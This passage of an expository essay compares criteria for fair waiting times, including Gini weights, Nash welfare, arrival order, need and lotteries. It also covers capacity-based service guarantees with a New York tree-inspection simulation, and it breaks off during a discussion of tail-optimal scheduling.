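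| Generalized Gini | g_1W_(1) + … + g_nW_(n), where g_1 ≥ g_2 ≥ … ≥ g_n and the g's add up to 1 | Who the people are and what they need |

A percentile target ignores how long the waits above that percentile are. If Q's ten long waits grew from 50 minutes to 500, the 90th percentile would still be 4 minutes. The percentile can also get worse when waits become more equal. If one person's wait falls from 50 minutes to 49 and another's rises from 4 to 5, the 90th percentile rises from 4 to 5. This violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, which Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, state as a requirement that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one count as an improvement.

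A more basic problem with the maximum wait is that it may not improve when some people wait less and nobody waits more. If 99 people's waits fall from 10 minutes to 1 and the last person still waits 10, the maximum does not change. Mandal and Gan (2023) show in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the benefit of the worst-off person violates Pareto optimality for this reason. A common fix is to break ties by the second-longest wait, then the third, and so on.

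The generalized Gini function avoids both problems if every weight is positive and each is smaller than the one before. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) state in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the function improves when anyone gains and nobody loses, satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, and does not depend on who holds which place in the distribution. Their version ranks benefits and gives the largest weight to the smallest. For waits, the office gives the largest weight to the longest wait and minimizes the weighted total.

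Several other criteria are special cases. Equal weights give the mean, equal weights on the k longest waits give the worst-share average, and putting all the weight on the longest wait gives the maximum. The 90th percentile isn't one, because it puts all the weight on the eleventh-longest wait of the hundred and none on the ten longer ones.

The Gini figures in the table use weights that fall in equal steps, so each figure equals the average of the longer wait in a randomly picked pair, where the same person can be picked twice. Under Q, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the two waited 50 minutes, so the figure is 0.19 × 50 + 0.81 × 4 = 12.7 minutes.

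A simpler member of the family is a blend of the mean and the worst-tenth average:

(1 − λ) × mean + λ × average of the longest tenth

In the example, Q is best only if λ is below 0.7 percent. R is best from there up to about 11 percent, and P is best above that. Officials who give the longest waits at least 1 percent of the weight should therefore reject Q, even if they disagree on the exact weight.

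Mandal and Gan prefer Nash social welfare, which multiplies everyone's benefits together. They prove that only this measure, or one that ranks outcomes identically, satisfies all four of their axioms. One axiom requires the ranking to depend only on the ratios between each person's benefits under different outcomes, so rescaling someone's benefits cannot change it. The generalized Gini function violates this axiom.

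Nash welfare is awkward to apply to waits, however, because shorter waits are better. Minimizing the product of the waits would select Q, the most unequal policy. An office could instead multiply the minutes that each person saves compared with some very long wait, but the best policy then depends on the wait chosen for comparison. R is best if that wait is 60 minutes, and Q is best if it is 1,000 minutes. The Gini weights at least make the preference for equality explicit.

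### When the long waits fall on one group

Suppose that the 100 people include a group of 20, and that Q's ten long waits all fall on this group. Its members wait 27 minutes on average and everyone else waits 4. Every figure for Q in the first table stays the same, because those criteria depend only on the lengths of the waits, not on who has them. Mandal and Gan treat this property, anonymity, as an axiom. It prevents favoritism, but it also means that the figures don't show that half of one group waits 50 minutes and nobody else does.

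The gap between the groups is 23 minutes, and the worst-off group's mean is 27. If that group had had only its proportional share of the ten long waits, which is two, both groups would have averaged 8.6 minutes. Some gap can arise by chance. If the long waits fell at random, that group would get at least four of them about one time in nine, and the gap would then be almost six minutes or more. It would get all ten about once in a hundred million tries.

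An office could close the gap by leaving the group's waits as they are and raising everyone else's from 4 minutes to 27. Philosophers call this levelling down, since it makes some people worse off without helping anyone. It is no improvement by the worst-off group's mean, which stays at 27. Under P, the group's mean falls from 27 to 10, while everyone else waits six minutes longer. Neither group criterion measures inequality within the group. Both give the same result whether all 20 members wait 27 minutes or half wait 4 and half wait 50, so an auditor also needs a measure of the longest waits.

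### Minimizing total delay and compensating the losers

The case for the mean starts from impartiality. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a measure of social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities. His impartial observer argument concerns someone who judges a policy as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. That person would expect to wait 8.6 minutes under Q and 10 under P, and would choose Q if each minute did the same harm. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) reconstructs and criticizes this argument.

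The possibility of compensation strengthens the case for Q. Moving from P to Q saves 90 people six minutes each, or 540 minutes in total, and makes ten others wait 40 minutes longer each, or 400 in total. If the 90 gave the ten something worth 400 minutes, the ten would be no worse off and the 90 would still be ahead by 140 minutes, a surplus the office gives up if it rejects Q.

A utilitarian need not choose Q. If the harm of a wait grows with the square of its length, the average harm is 100 under P, 109 under R and 264 under Q, so minimizing total harm means choosing P. Utilitarians can therefore protect people from very long waits without valuing equality itself, provided that somebody has estimated how harm grows with the length of a wait.

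The weakness is that agencies rarely pay the compensation. They would have to identify the losers, value the damage and pay people who may already struggle with forms. Without payment, ten people each lose 40 minutes so that others can each save six. Fan and colleagues describe what customers might experience when a delivery company's software maximizes completed deliveries. Service to some places gets worse, engineers raise the weight on deliveries there, and service then gets worse elsewhere. The example is invented, but the problem is general because a weighted sum can be highest when somebody gets nothing. With equal weights, benefits of 10 and 0 give a higher total than benefits of 4 and 4.

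### Serving by need

People who favor serving by need argue that waits matter because of what happens to people while they wait. Ten minutes may be trivial for someone with a sprained wrist and fatal for someone whose heart has stopped, so giving them the same wait would be far from equal treatment.

Suppose that delay hurts ten of the 100 people five times as much as it hurts the others. If those ten get short waits under Q, its need-weighted mean is 7.3 minutes. This is better than 10 for P, or 8.0 for R with the ten also at the front. If the ten are instead the people who wait 50 minutes, Q's need-weighted mean is 20.4 minutes. Q's ordinary mean is 8.6 minutes in both cases. Q can be the best policy or the worst, depending on who gets the long waits.

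John and Millum (2020) note in *First Come, First Served?* that people commonly criticize a pure queue when it passes over easily identified people in greater need. Triage and organ allocation sort candidates by medical criteria and use waiting time to choose among people whose claims are roughly equal. The United States also gives hard-to-match kidney patients priority for the rare organ that suits them, since other patients can expect many more matches.

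The approach depends on someone measuring need, and a wrong score sends a person to the back of the queue, just as a wrong prediction of case length does. In a busy system, people with modest needs may also wait a very long time because more urgent cases keep arriving. Ranking by need also doesn't help choose among people whose needs are equal. *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care* (Haustein and Jox, 2024) describes a psychiatric day hospital where all eligible patients have roughly equal claims, so the hospital needs another rule to choose among them.

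### Treating arrivals equally, in order

Serving people in the order they arrive has a long legal history. The US Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required companies to send messages "in the order of their reception", except for government dispatches, as Perry and Zarsky (2013) recount in *Queues in Law*.

John and Millum test the moral force of this rule with a supermarket line. A shopper with a full cart needs five minutes at the checkout, and the woman behind needs one. In order of arrival, they finish after five and six minutes. If she cuts in, she finishes after one minute and the first shopper after six, so she saves five minutes and the first shopper loses one. Most people would still be outraged, yet they accept an express lane that lets her leave first because she needs less time. John and Millum conclude that arriving first creates no general right to be served first. In their view,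 people have a duty to follow the rules of a reasonably just queue, but whoever designs the queue may choose other rules.

They argue that arrival order is often a good choice when people have similar needs. Staff can start serving at once without collecting information about everyone, and nobody gets ahead through money or connections. In one of their examples, two new patients need a kidney each day and one kidney a day becomes available. In order of arrival, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. Swapping the third and fifth patients changes the waits to 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The total is still nine days, but the sum of squared differences from the mean rises from 5.5 to 9.5. The hospital could make everyone wait three days by holding back the first kidneys, but that would be levelling down, with five patients worse off and nobody better off.

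Che and Tercieux (2023), in *Optimal Queue Design*, support arrival order on different grounds. They study a designer who controls who may join, the order of service and what people learn about their place, but must give people a reason to stay. Under a mild condition, the best design serves people in order of arrival and tells them only whether to join or stay. This conflicts with one of John and Millum's arguments, that a queue is efficient because people can see how long it is and decide whether to wait.

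Researchers who measure fairness in queues disagree about how much arrival order should count. Sandmann's *Analysis of a Queueing Fairness Measure* sets out two principles. The first, seniority, is that if two cases need equal service, the earlier arrival should finish first. The second is that if two cases arrive together, the shorter one should finish first. Avi-Itzhak and Levy's *On measuring fairness in queues* studies order fairness, which covers only seniority and in the long run amounts to measuring unfairness by the variance of waits. Response time divided by service time, which is used to compare shortest-first rules with processor sharing, ignores arrival order.

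Sandmann's measure covers both principles. For each person, it counts the later arrivals who finish before them and the cases at least as long as theirs that they have to wait for. For one server at a load of 0.9, with exponential service times, the average count is 4.5 under oldest-first and 12.6 under newest-first. Shortest-first has the lowest average of the three, but its counts vary more from person to person than those under oldest-first. When Sandmann includes this spread by multiplying the average by the standard deviation, oldest-first ranks as fairer than shortest-first in a busy system.

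The strongest objection to serving people in order of arrival is that it is fair only if they have a similar chance of arriving early. For example, a city that handles reports in the order it receives them favors the neighborhoods quickest to report. John and Millum accept that background injustice can weaken the case for a queue, and recommend mixed systems for many services.

### Guaranteeing everyone a limit

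A limit on waits protects individuals from having to wait too long for other people's convenience. Under Q, ten people each wait 40 minutes longer than they would under P so that 90 others can each save six minutes. Each of the ten has a more serious complaint about Q than any of the 90 has about P. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) gives emergency aid as a case where a government must keep every population above a basic threshold, even if concentrating resources elsewhere would do more good in total.

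People can also plan around a limit and tell whether the service has met it. Setting a limit can also be more efficient than minimizing the longest wait, which would require P. A limit of 24 minutes allows R, which is 1.2 minutes faster on average.

Critics can fairly object that no principle makes 24 minutes acceptable and 25 unacceptable. A service could also meet the limit by making all 100 people wait 24 minutes, so it needs a second criterion, such as the lowest need-weighted mean, to choose among the policies that comply. The limit is also useless if the service lacks the capacity to meet it. Still, a limit combined with a second criterion requires less agreement than the other views. People who disagree about the value of equality may all accept that 50 minutes is too long, and in this example avoiding it adds 12 seconds of waiting per person.

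### Fairness of chances and fairness of results

Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, distinguish bottlenecks, where everyone eventually gets the good, from scarcity, where some people never do. In a bottleneck, waiting time is what needs to be shared fairly, and a queue does that best. Under scarcity, they argue, a lottery is the fairest way to share the chance of getting the good. If 140 people a day apply to a service whose staff can serve 100, promising everyone a place in line hides the fact that some of them will never reach the front.

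A lottery distributes chances rather than results, so expected waits can be misleading when the result lasts. Suppose one coin toss permanently decides which of two neighborhoods gets fast service. Residents of the winning neighborhood will always wait 4 minutes, and residents of the other will always wait 50. Before the toss, the expected wait is 27 minutes in both neighborhoods, but afterward residents of the losing one wait 46 minutes longer every day.

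The same numbers arise from two ways of writing down concern for the worst-off group. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) contrasts them for costs:

largest expected cost = max_i E[c_i]

expected largest cost = E[max_i c_i]

In the coin example, the first is 27 minutes and the second is 50. If the office tossed the coin again every morning, both figures would be the same for each day, but over 250 working days each neighborhood's average wait would usually fall within three minutes of 27. Alternating the fast days between neighborhoods would make the averages equal without relying on chance. Someone who visits only once would still wait either 4 minutes or 50.

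*Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) shows how much fairness in expectation can differ from fairness in the outcome. In its example, Tina, who wants tuna, and Sam, who wants salmon, divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds each yield 5 tons of both fish. The third has a 1 percent chance of yielding 1,000 tons of tuna and an independent 1 percent chance of yielding 1,000 tons of salmon. Giving Tina the two known grounds and Sam the third is fair in expectation, at 10 tons each, but the chance that neither envies the other afterwards is only 0.99 percent. If each gets a known ground and Sam also gets the third, the division looks unfair beforehand, but there is a 99 percent chance that neither will envy the other afterwards.

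That conflict depends on a rare, enormous prize. Igarashi and Oh also prove that if the catches follow Poisson distributions, which describe counts of independent events, a division that is fair in expectation has the best possible chance of being free of envy afterwards. By analogy, expected waits may be a reasonable guide when delays come from many small, independent events, but they are a poor guide when one decision fixes everyone's waits for years.

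Lawyers and economists call this the ex ante/ex post problem, as Adler and Sanchirico (2006) do in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) finds a serious flaw in each approach, and the example of the two neighborhoods shows both.

Suppose both neighborhoods now wait 28 minutes for certain, and an official who dislikes inequality considers the permanent coin toss instead. The toss would leave one neighborhood waiting 4 minutes and the other 50, and the official would reject either result if someone proposed it directly. But if the official compares only expected waits, they would approve the toss, because it lowers each neighborhood's expected wait to 27 minutes.

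Looking only at results can also lead an official to overrule everyone affected. Suppose the coin decides whether both neighborhoods wait 4 minutes or both wait 50, and residents care only about their average wait. They would all prefer this gamble, which averages 27 minutes, to a certain wait of 28. An official who measures harm by the square of each wait gets an average of 1,258 for the gamble and 784 for the certain wait, and so chooses the certain wait even though the gamble creates no inequality.

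Fleurbaey's solution is to find, for each possible result, the wait that would be as bad as the actual distribution if everyone had it, and then to average these waits over the possible results. With squared waits, 4 and 50 minutes are as bad as 35.5 minutes for both people, since √((4² + 50²) ÷ 2) = 35.5, so the unequal gamble is worse than 28 minutes. The shared gamble counts as 4 or 50 minutes, which averages 27, so it is better than 28. The method's practical drawback is that the official usually can't judge one part of the population separately from the rest.

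The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize is fairer than just giving it to one of two people. Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, it has to count as part of what each person receives. Critics of Diamond's view have asked why one shouldn't keep tossing new coins after each result. That question is a puzzle for a single prize, but tossing again makes sense for a service that people use every week, because repeated tosses make the results more equal as well as the chances.

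### The dispute among reinforcement learning researchers

Researchers who train programs to serve several people at once face the same choice. They combine everyone's benefits with a welfare function W, such as the generalized Gini function or Nash welfare. If G is the list of benefits from one run of the program, they can maximize either

expected welfare, E[W(G)], or welfare of expected outcomes, W(E[G])

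*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the welfare of expected outcomes as the standard choice in the field. Fan and colleagues argue for expected welfare instead, because they don't want to call a program fair if it is unfair every time it runs. In their example, one program gives a benefit of 1 to one of two users at random and nothing to the other. A second program gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The Nash welfare of expected outcomes is 0.5 for the random program, slightly higher than for the second. But the random program's expected Nash welfare is zero, because every run leaves one of the users with nothing.

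*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position. It argues that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, so researchers must maximize the welfare of expected outcomes. The nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but it doesn't show which one is fair. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies*, by Siddique and colleagues, also shows that random programs can score higher than predictable ones, because its objective rewards the equal chances that a coin toss provides.

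Their position is stronger when a program serves the same users many times and gains in one run can make up for losses in another. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends the welfare of expected outcomes where benefits accumulate over many runs. It recommends expected welfare where each run matters by itself, as with a patient who cares about their own treatment and not the average over all patients. By that test, a program that schedules surgeries should use expected welfare. One that assigns street repairs among the same neighborhoods every week could use the welfare of expected outcomes, as long as its choices don't give one neighborhood a lasting advantage.

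Fairness in every run is also harder to achieve. Dütting and colleagues study a decision-maker who divides a fixed budget among n requests that arrive one at a time, and compare the result with that of a planner who knows the future. If fairness applies to expected outcomes, the decision-maker can guarantee at least half of the planner's score. If it applies to each run, and the welfare function gives strong priority to the worst-off, the guarantee falls to 1/n of the planner's score, or 1 percent with 100 requests. Dividing the budget equally would achieve the same guarantee. These are worst cases in a model without a queue, but they suggest why a designer might prefer to promise fair averages. Anyone who makes that choice should state the period over which the average applies, because a person who waits 50 minutes today doesn't benefit when someone else has a short wait tomorrow.

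## Setting waiting-time guarantees that capacity can support

Many cities publish limits on how long residents' requests should take. Since 2008, New York City has required its agencies to set response times for requests to 311, its non-emergency service line. The parks department's published times are 8 days for illegal tree damage and 14 days for a hazard, but *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) shows that inspectors usually reach hazards sooner. Many requests from 2019 to 2022 waited longer than the published time, and some never got an inspection.

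Cities often base waiting-time guarantees on past performance. Houston, for example, picks a time that departments can meet for 90 percent of requests, based on earlier periods. This keeps the guarantees realistic but also makes past priorities official policy. If politicians choose the times instead, they may promise more than the staff can do. Liu and Garg choose the guarantees and the staffing together, so that the guarantees reflect a stated goal and still fit the available capacity.

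### How much capacity a guarantee uses

A guarantee of z days, missed with probability at most α, is a percentile target for a share 1 − α of requests. Suppose that one team takes requests in order of arrival. They arrive at random, s a day on average, and the team can complete μ inspections a day. If inspection times are exponentially distributed, so are response times, and the chance that a request takes longer than z days is

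e^(−(μ − s)z)

Blanco, Martínez-Antón and Puerto (2026), in *Exponential Conic Optimization for Multi-Regime Service System Design*, use the same standard result. The team keeps its guarantee if this chance is at most α, which requires

μ − s ≥ a/z, where a = −log α

The left side is the team's capacity slack, in inspections a day. For a 90 percent guarantee, α is 0.1 and a is about 2.30. A ten-day guarantee then needs slack of 0.23 inspections a day, and a one-day guarantee needs 2.3. Raising the guarantee from 90 to 99 percent doubles the slack needed for the same number of days.

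The required slack, a/z, doesn't depend on the number of requests. An area with 40 requests a day needs the same slack to promise a one-day response as an area with one. That slack is about 5 percent of the busy area's capacity and 70 percent of the quiet area's, so small teams have to keep a much larger share of their capacity free to offer short guarantees.

The same arithmetic works for a limit on the average time of the slowest tenth of requests. Under an exponential distribution, requests that run past the 90th percentile take another 1/(μ − s) days on average. Keeping the average for the slowest tenth down to z days therefore needs slack of 3.30/z, 43 percent more than guaranteeing that 90 percent of requests finish within z days. Blanco and colleagues include limits on the worst-served share in a method for setting capacity, which they test on New York ambulance data.

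A city has a separate queue for each category of request in each area. In Liu and Garg's model, each queue has a guaranteed share of its area's inspectors, who help with other queues when their own is empty. If C is the city's total capacity and E is what remains after the average daily work, the city can keep all its guarantees as long as

sum of a/z over all queues ≤ E

Suppose that E is 2 and the city has promised a five-day response in four queues, each with 90 percent reliability. These promises use 1.84 of the slack, so a fifth guarantee would have to be about 15 days. The test is conservative because it ignores help from inspectors whose own queues are empty. But a city that has used all its slack can shorten one group's guarantee only by lengthening another's, as with the conservation law for priority classes.

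### Dividing the slack between two areas

Liu and Garg call a set of guarantees efficient if it minimizes the total of volume × risk × z over all queues, with risk as the delay weight. Shortening a guarantee by a small amount saves cost in proportion to volume × risk and uses slack in proportion to 1/z². The total is lowest when the last bit of slack saves the same amount everywhere, which happens when

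z is proportional to 1/√(volume × risk)

A queue with four times the volume, or four times the risk, therefore gets a guarantee half as long.

The equal-cost solution instead gives each request in a category the same expected cost in every area. If the city inspects every request, risk multiplied by the guaranteed number of days must be the same in every area, so an area whose requests are twice as risky gets a guarantee half as long. If risk is also equal, every area gets the same number of days.

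Suppose two areas with equal risk receive 4 and 1 requests a day, and the city inspects every request. Let α be 0.1 and the slack be 2, so the city can do 7 inspections a day.

| | Efficient | Equal-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee, busy area | 1.73 days | 2.30 days |
| Guarantee, quiet area | 3.45 days | 2.30 days |
| Slack, busy and quiet | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1 and 1 |
| Capacity, busy and quiet | 5.33 and 1.67 | 5 and 2 |
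| Total cost (volume × days) | 10.4 | 11.5 |

Giving both areas the same guarantee raises the total guaranteed wait, summed over all requests, by about 11 percent. The city has to move a third of an inspection per day from the busy area to the quiet one, which shortens the quiet area's guarantee by 1.15 days and lengthens the busy area's by 0.58 days. The total rises because the busy area receives four times as many requests.

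Under the efficient plan, the quiet area's inspectors are busy 60 percent of the time and the busy area's 75 percent, yet the quiet area's waiting-time guarantee is twice as long. A manager who looked only at workloads might conclude that the quiet area had too many inspectors.

### When equality is expensive

The price of equity is the extra cost of the equal-cost solution divided by the cost of the efficient one, which is 11 percent in this example. With ten times as much slack, the efficient guarantees shrink to 0.17 and 0.35 days and the equal ones to 0.23. Because every guarantee shrinks by the same factor, the absolute cost of equality falls tenfold, from 1.15 to 0.115, but the price of equity stays at 11 percent. With a tenth of the original slack, the efficient guarantees would be 17 and 35 days and the equal ones 23, although total capacity would have fallen by only about a quarter,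 from 7 inspections a day to 5.2.

The percentage does fall as slack grows if the city leaves some requests uninspected and counts a fixed penalty for each. If it drops an extra 2 percent of requests at random in both areas and counts each as 100 days, the price of equity is about 6 percent with slack of 2 and 1 percent with slack of 20. It falls because the penalty makes up more of the total as delays shrink.

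The efficiency lost by giving areas equal guarantees also depends on how much the areas differ. If two areas have the same volume and risk, the efficient guarantees are already equal, so the loss is zero. With equal risk and every request inspected, the loss is 36 percent when one area has 16 times the volume of the other, and 67 percent at 100 times. The absolute loss is therefore largest when areas differ greatly and there is little spare capacity.

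In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis measure a related quantity, the share of the largest possible total benefit that a fair allocation gives up, and prove upper bounds on it for a wide class of problems. When every party could get the same maximum benefit, putting the worst-off first loses at most 11 percent with two parties and 44 percent with five. Maximizing Nash welfare, also called proportional fairness, loses at most 8.6 percent with two parties. In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), Cao, Ding and Granot lower the 8.6 percent bound to 6.7 percent.

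These bounds don't carry over to Liu and Garg's percentages, because a fair allocation can't lose more than 100 percent of the benefit but can have a cost several times the minimum. The 11 percent in the two-area example matches the bound for two parties only by coincidence. Cao and colleagues also point out that one can't assume equal maximum benefits when benefits have a natural unit, such as hours of delay. Without that assumption, the bounds are much higher, and they are highest when one party could gain a great deal and the others very little. Both approaches therefore suggest that a planner should look first at how much the groups differ.

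### A simulation of New York's tree inspections

The formulas give no finite guarantee for a city without spare capacity. In 2019, New York's parks department received about 75,000 requests in six categories and completed about 48,000 inspections. The theory also takes the share of requests inspected in each queue as given, but in practice managers decide which requests to drop. Liu and Garg therefore simulated the department.

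The simulation received the real requests from 2019 on the days they arrived and ran the year three times in a row. Each day, the simulated department had as many inspections to allocate as the real one had performed citywide. A policy set each borough's share of inspections, each category's priority within the borough, and the chance that a waiting request was kept at a periodic review. These reviews, held every 26 to 80 days depending on the borough, imitated managers dropping requests that seem less urgent.

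The simulated cost per request in each category and borough was

priority weight × (share inspected × median delay + share not inspected × 100 days)

The 100-day penalty keeps a policy from looking fast just by discarding old requests. Weights ranged from 4 for pruning and for root, sewer and sidewalk problems to 10 for hazards. Efficiency loss was the total cost over all requests. Equity loss was the gap in cost per request between the highest-cost and lowest-cost boroughs, summed over the six categories.

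Liu and Garg searched for good policies with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores of earlier trials to choose the next one. They tried 3,200 policies when searching for each extreme and 2,304 when searching for compromises. They then took policies chosen on 2019 data and tested them on the requests and inspection capacity of 2021 and 2022. The table gives efficiency loss followed by equity loss, each as a multiple of the historical level for that year.

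| Data | Most efficient policy | Most equitable policy | Balanced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.45 |
| 2021 | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.46 | 0.74, 0.52 |
| 2022 | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.50 |

On the 2019 data, the most equitable policy cost 12.8 percent more than the most efficient one. The balanced policy cost only 1 percent more and achieved nearly all of the gain in equity. All three policies performed better than the department actually had in both later years, though their ranking changed. On the 2021 data, the policy chosen for equity was also the most efficient. The tests are stronger evidence that the department could improve than that any one policy is best.

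Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling the Queue* that an equity term slowed their system for classifying New York building complaints by 4 to 7 percent. They call this consistent with Liu and Garg's theoretical bound on the price of equity. That bound depends on how much the efficient costs differ between areas, so it doesn't imply that the price is small everywhere.

### Why both measures improved, and who lost

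Efficiency and equity could improve together because the historical policy was far from the best on either. Very long delays in one borough raise both the citywide total and the gap between boroughs, so reducing those delays lowers both.

The balanced policy mainly changed which requests got an inspection. In the Bronx, the department had inspected 82 percent of hazard requests and 85 percent of pruning requests. Under the balanced policy, those shares were 95 and 10 percent. Little of the change came from moving inspectors between boroughs, since no borough's share of inspections changed by more than 2.4 percentage points.

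The gain in efficiency therefore depends on the priority weights, which Liu and Garg set with advice from department staff. Foresters' risk ratings differed much less between categories than those weights did. When Liu and Garg rescored the balanced policy using the foresters' ratings as weights, its efficiency loss was only 3 percent below the historical level, and with equal weights it was 3 percent above. They did not search for new policies suited to these weights, which might have done better. The gain in equity depended less on the weights, and equity loss was still about 40 percent below the historical level under equal weights.

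Officials who saw only the total equity score of 0.45 would also miss that the balanced policy widens one gap between boroughs. For root, sewer and sidewalk problems, the department had inspected 15 percent of requests in Manhattan and 56 to 69 percent in the other boroughs. Under the balanced policy, the shares were 99 percent in Manhattan and 11 to 26 percent elsewhere. By the study's cost formula, the gap in this category more than doubled and accounted for about 70 percent of the remaining equity loss.

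The assumed penalty for not inspecting a request also has a large influence. For a pruning request in Queens under the balanced policy, delay adds about one day to the average cost before weighting, and the chance of no inspection adds 93. Liu and Garg repeated the search with a penalty of 200 days and again found policies that did better than the historical record on both measures. But the higher penalty tended to make the policies drop even more low-priority requests, because inspections went where the weights were highest.

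Another weakness is that the main simulation judges policies by the median delay among inspected requests, although the theory concerns guarantees for a large share of requests, such as 90 percent. In 2019, the median delay for hazards was 4 days in Brooklyn and 1 day in Manhattan, while the 75th percentile was 38 days in Brooklyn and 1 day in Manhattan. Liu and Garg also ran the search with 75th percentiles and still found policies that improved both measures, but they did not test delays for the slowest tenth of requests.

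All these outcomes are simulated, and they cover inspections rather than repairs. The parks department has seen the results but has not adopted guarantees based on them. The simulation leaves out the extra capacity that the department told Liu and Garg it sometimes brings in for a few months to work through low-priority requests.

### Pooling staff across areas

If the city in the two-area example merges its two teams and puts all requests in one queue, the slack of 2 has to support only one guarantee, so everyone gets 2.30/2 = 1.15 days. That is shorter than either area's guarantee under the efficient plan, and the total cost falls by 44 percent. Separate teams need more slack because one can be idle while the other has a backlog. Liu and Garg prove that efficient pooling shortens the guarantee in every area and category, as long as inspectors lose no time traveling between areas.

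In the New York simulation, pooling reduced efficiency loss by only about 5.1 percent compared with the best policy for separate borough teams, which is less than half the price of equity. Liu and Garg consider this consistent with their theory, which predicts that pooling helps less when areas are very different.

The borough figures give that explanation limited support. If risk were equal and the city inspected every request, the boroughs' shares of requests would imply a gain from pooling of 78 percent and a price of equity of 11 percent. Unequal drop rates could raise the theoretical price of equity, but they don't explain why the simulated gain from pooling is so small. A more likely reason is that pooling helps by giving idle inspectors work, and a department with 48,000 inspections for 75,000 requests seldom has idle inspectors. Most of the simulated cost comes from requests that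 nobody inspects, and pooling can't reduce their number much when the number of inspections is nearly fixed.

A service with some spare capacity and several small teams might therefore gain much more from pooling than New York would. Even in New York, the gain depends on the assumptions. Under one alternative combination of delay measure and penalty, it was about as large as the gap between the most efficient and most equitable policies.

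### Checking a guarantee against real queues

Actual response times often have a longer tail than the exponential formula predicts. The City of San Diego's *Get It Done Program Update* (2026) gives a median of 10 days for closing parks requests and a 90th percentile of 76 days. An exponential distribution with the same median would have a 90th percentile of 33 days. The San Diego figures combine 46 case types, and mixing fast and slow queues lengthens the tail even if each queue is exponential. An agency should therefore calculate a separate guarantee for each queue and compare it with that queue's recorded percentiles. This matters more once residents rely on the times. In February 2026, San Diego began showing people a committed resolution time when they submit a parks request (City of San Diego, 2026).

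The slack budget also assumes a queue in a steady state. If an agency starts with 300 overdue cases and has slack of two cases a day, it needs 150 days to clear them, and new requests may miss the guarantee in the meantime. St. Louis aims to remove hazardous trees within 30 days of a validated request. The city's *Forestry Division Data* attributes a missed target in the second quarter of 2026 to crews working through requests that were already more than 30 days old.

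Surges cause a similar problem. Liu and Garg left out 2020 because a tropical storm that August dominated the year's requests, and the city handles such emergencies with staff from other agencies. Such storms may be getting harder to treat as exceptions. *Perfect storm* (Gonella, 2026) reports that three storms in the first seven months of 2026 each brought New York more than 1,000 tree-related requests, up from an average of one such storm a year over the previous decade. A waiting-time guarantee needs either enough spare capacity to recover from surges or a published rule for suspending the guarantee.

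Finally, the agency needs enough data to tell whether it is meeting its guarantees. An area with one request a day produces 365 a year. If the true on-time rate is 90 percent and delays are independent, the recorded rate will fall between about 87 and 93 percent in 19 years out of 20. In a real queue, long delays come in clusters, so the range is wider.

Comparing areas can take even more data. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the true gap and the permitted one. If the rule allows a gap of 5 days, confirming that a true gap of 4.5 days complies takes about four times as much data as confirming a gap of 4. Limits on the longest waits can be especially hard to verify because few cases are that slow. A small office may have to combine several years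 of records to check whether its slowest tenth of cases meets the limit.

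## Ordering the queue to limit the longest waits

The calculations for waiting-time guarantees were based on a team taking requests in the order they arrive. A different order can sometimes shorten the longest waits without extra capacity. The best order depends largely on how much case lengths vary, and a rule that works very well for one workload can be the worst possible for another.

### Light and heavy tails

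In a light-tailed workload, the share of cases longer than a given length falls at least exponentially as that length increases. In a heavy-tailed workload, the share falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the length. Both workloads in this table have a mean case length of one hour.

| Share of cases longer than | Exponential | Power law with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.005% | 0.6% |
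| 20 hours | 0.0000002% | 0.2% |
| 100 hours | practically none | 0.02% |

Under this power law, doubling the length always divides the share of longer cases by about 2.8, however long the cases already are.

Strictly speaking, any workload with a maximum job length is light-tailed. In practice, a workload can be treated as heavy-tailed if its job lengths follow a power law over the range that produces the longest waits. Many computing workloads fit this description, but clinic appointments and telephone calls probably don't.

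Queueing theorists compare policies by P[T > t], the chance that a response time T exceeds a limit t, as t becomes very large. A policy is weakly tail-optimal if this chance stays within a constant factor of what any other policy can achieve. It is strongly tail-optimal if no other policy does better in the limit. Yu and Scully (2024), in *Strongly Tail-Optimal Scheduling in the Light-Tailed M/G/1*, give two practical reasons for studying the limit: guarantees usually concern high percentiles, and finding the best policy for one fixed t seems mathematically intractable.

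### When shortest-first is best, and when it is worst

Long delays usually have different causes in heavy-tailed and light-tailed workloads. Charlet and Van Houdt (2025) explain in *γ-CounterBoost* that with heavy tails the usual cause is one enormous case, which the literature calls a "catastrophe". With light tails it is a "conspiracy", a long period in which cases arrive faster and take longer than usual.

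SRPT, which always serves the case with the least work left, handles catastrophes well because short cases go ahead of the enormous one. The enormous case gets only the capacity that the others leave, so a case of length x takes about x/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load. At a load of 0.9, a 100-hour case takes about 1,000 hours. No policy on a single server has a better tail. Under oldest-first, everyone behind the enormous case also waits for it. With the power law in the table, doubling t therefore divides the chance that a case takes longer than t by only about 1.4, compared with 2.8 under SRPT.

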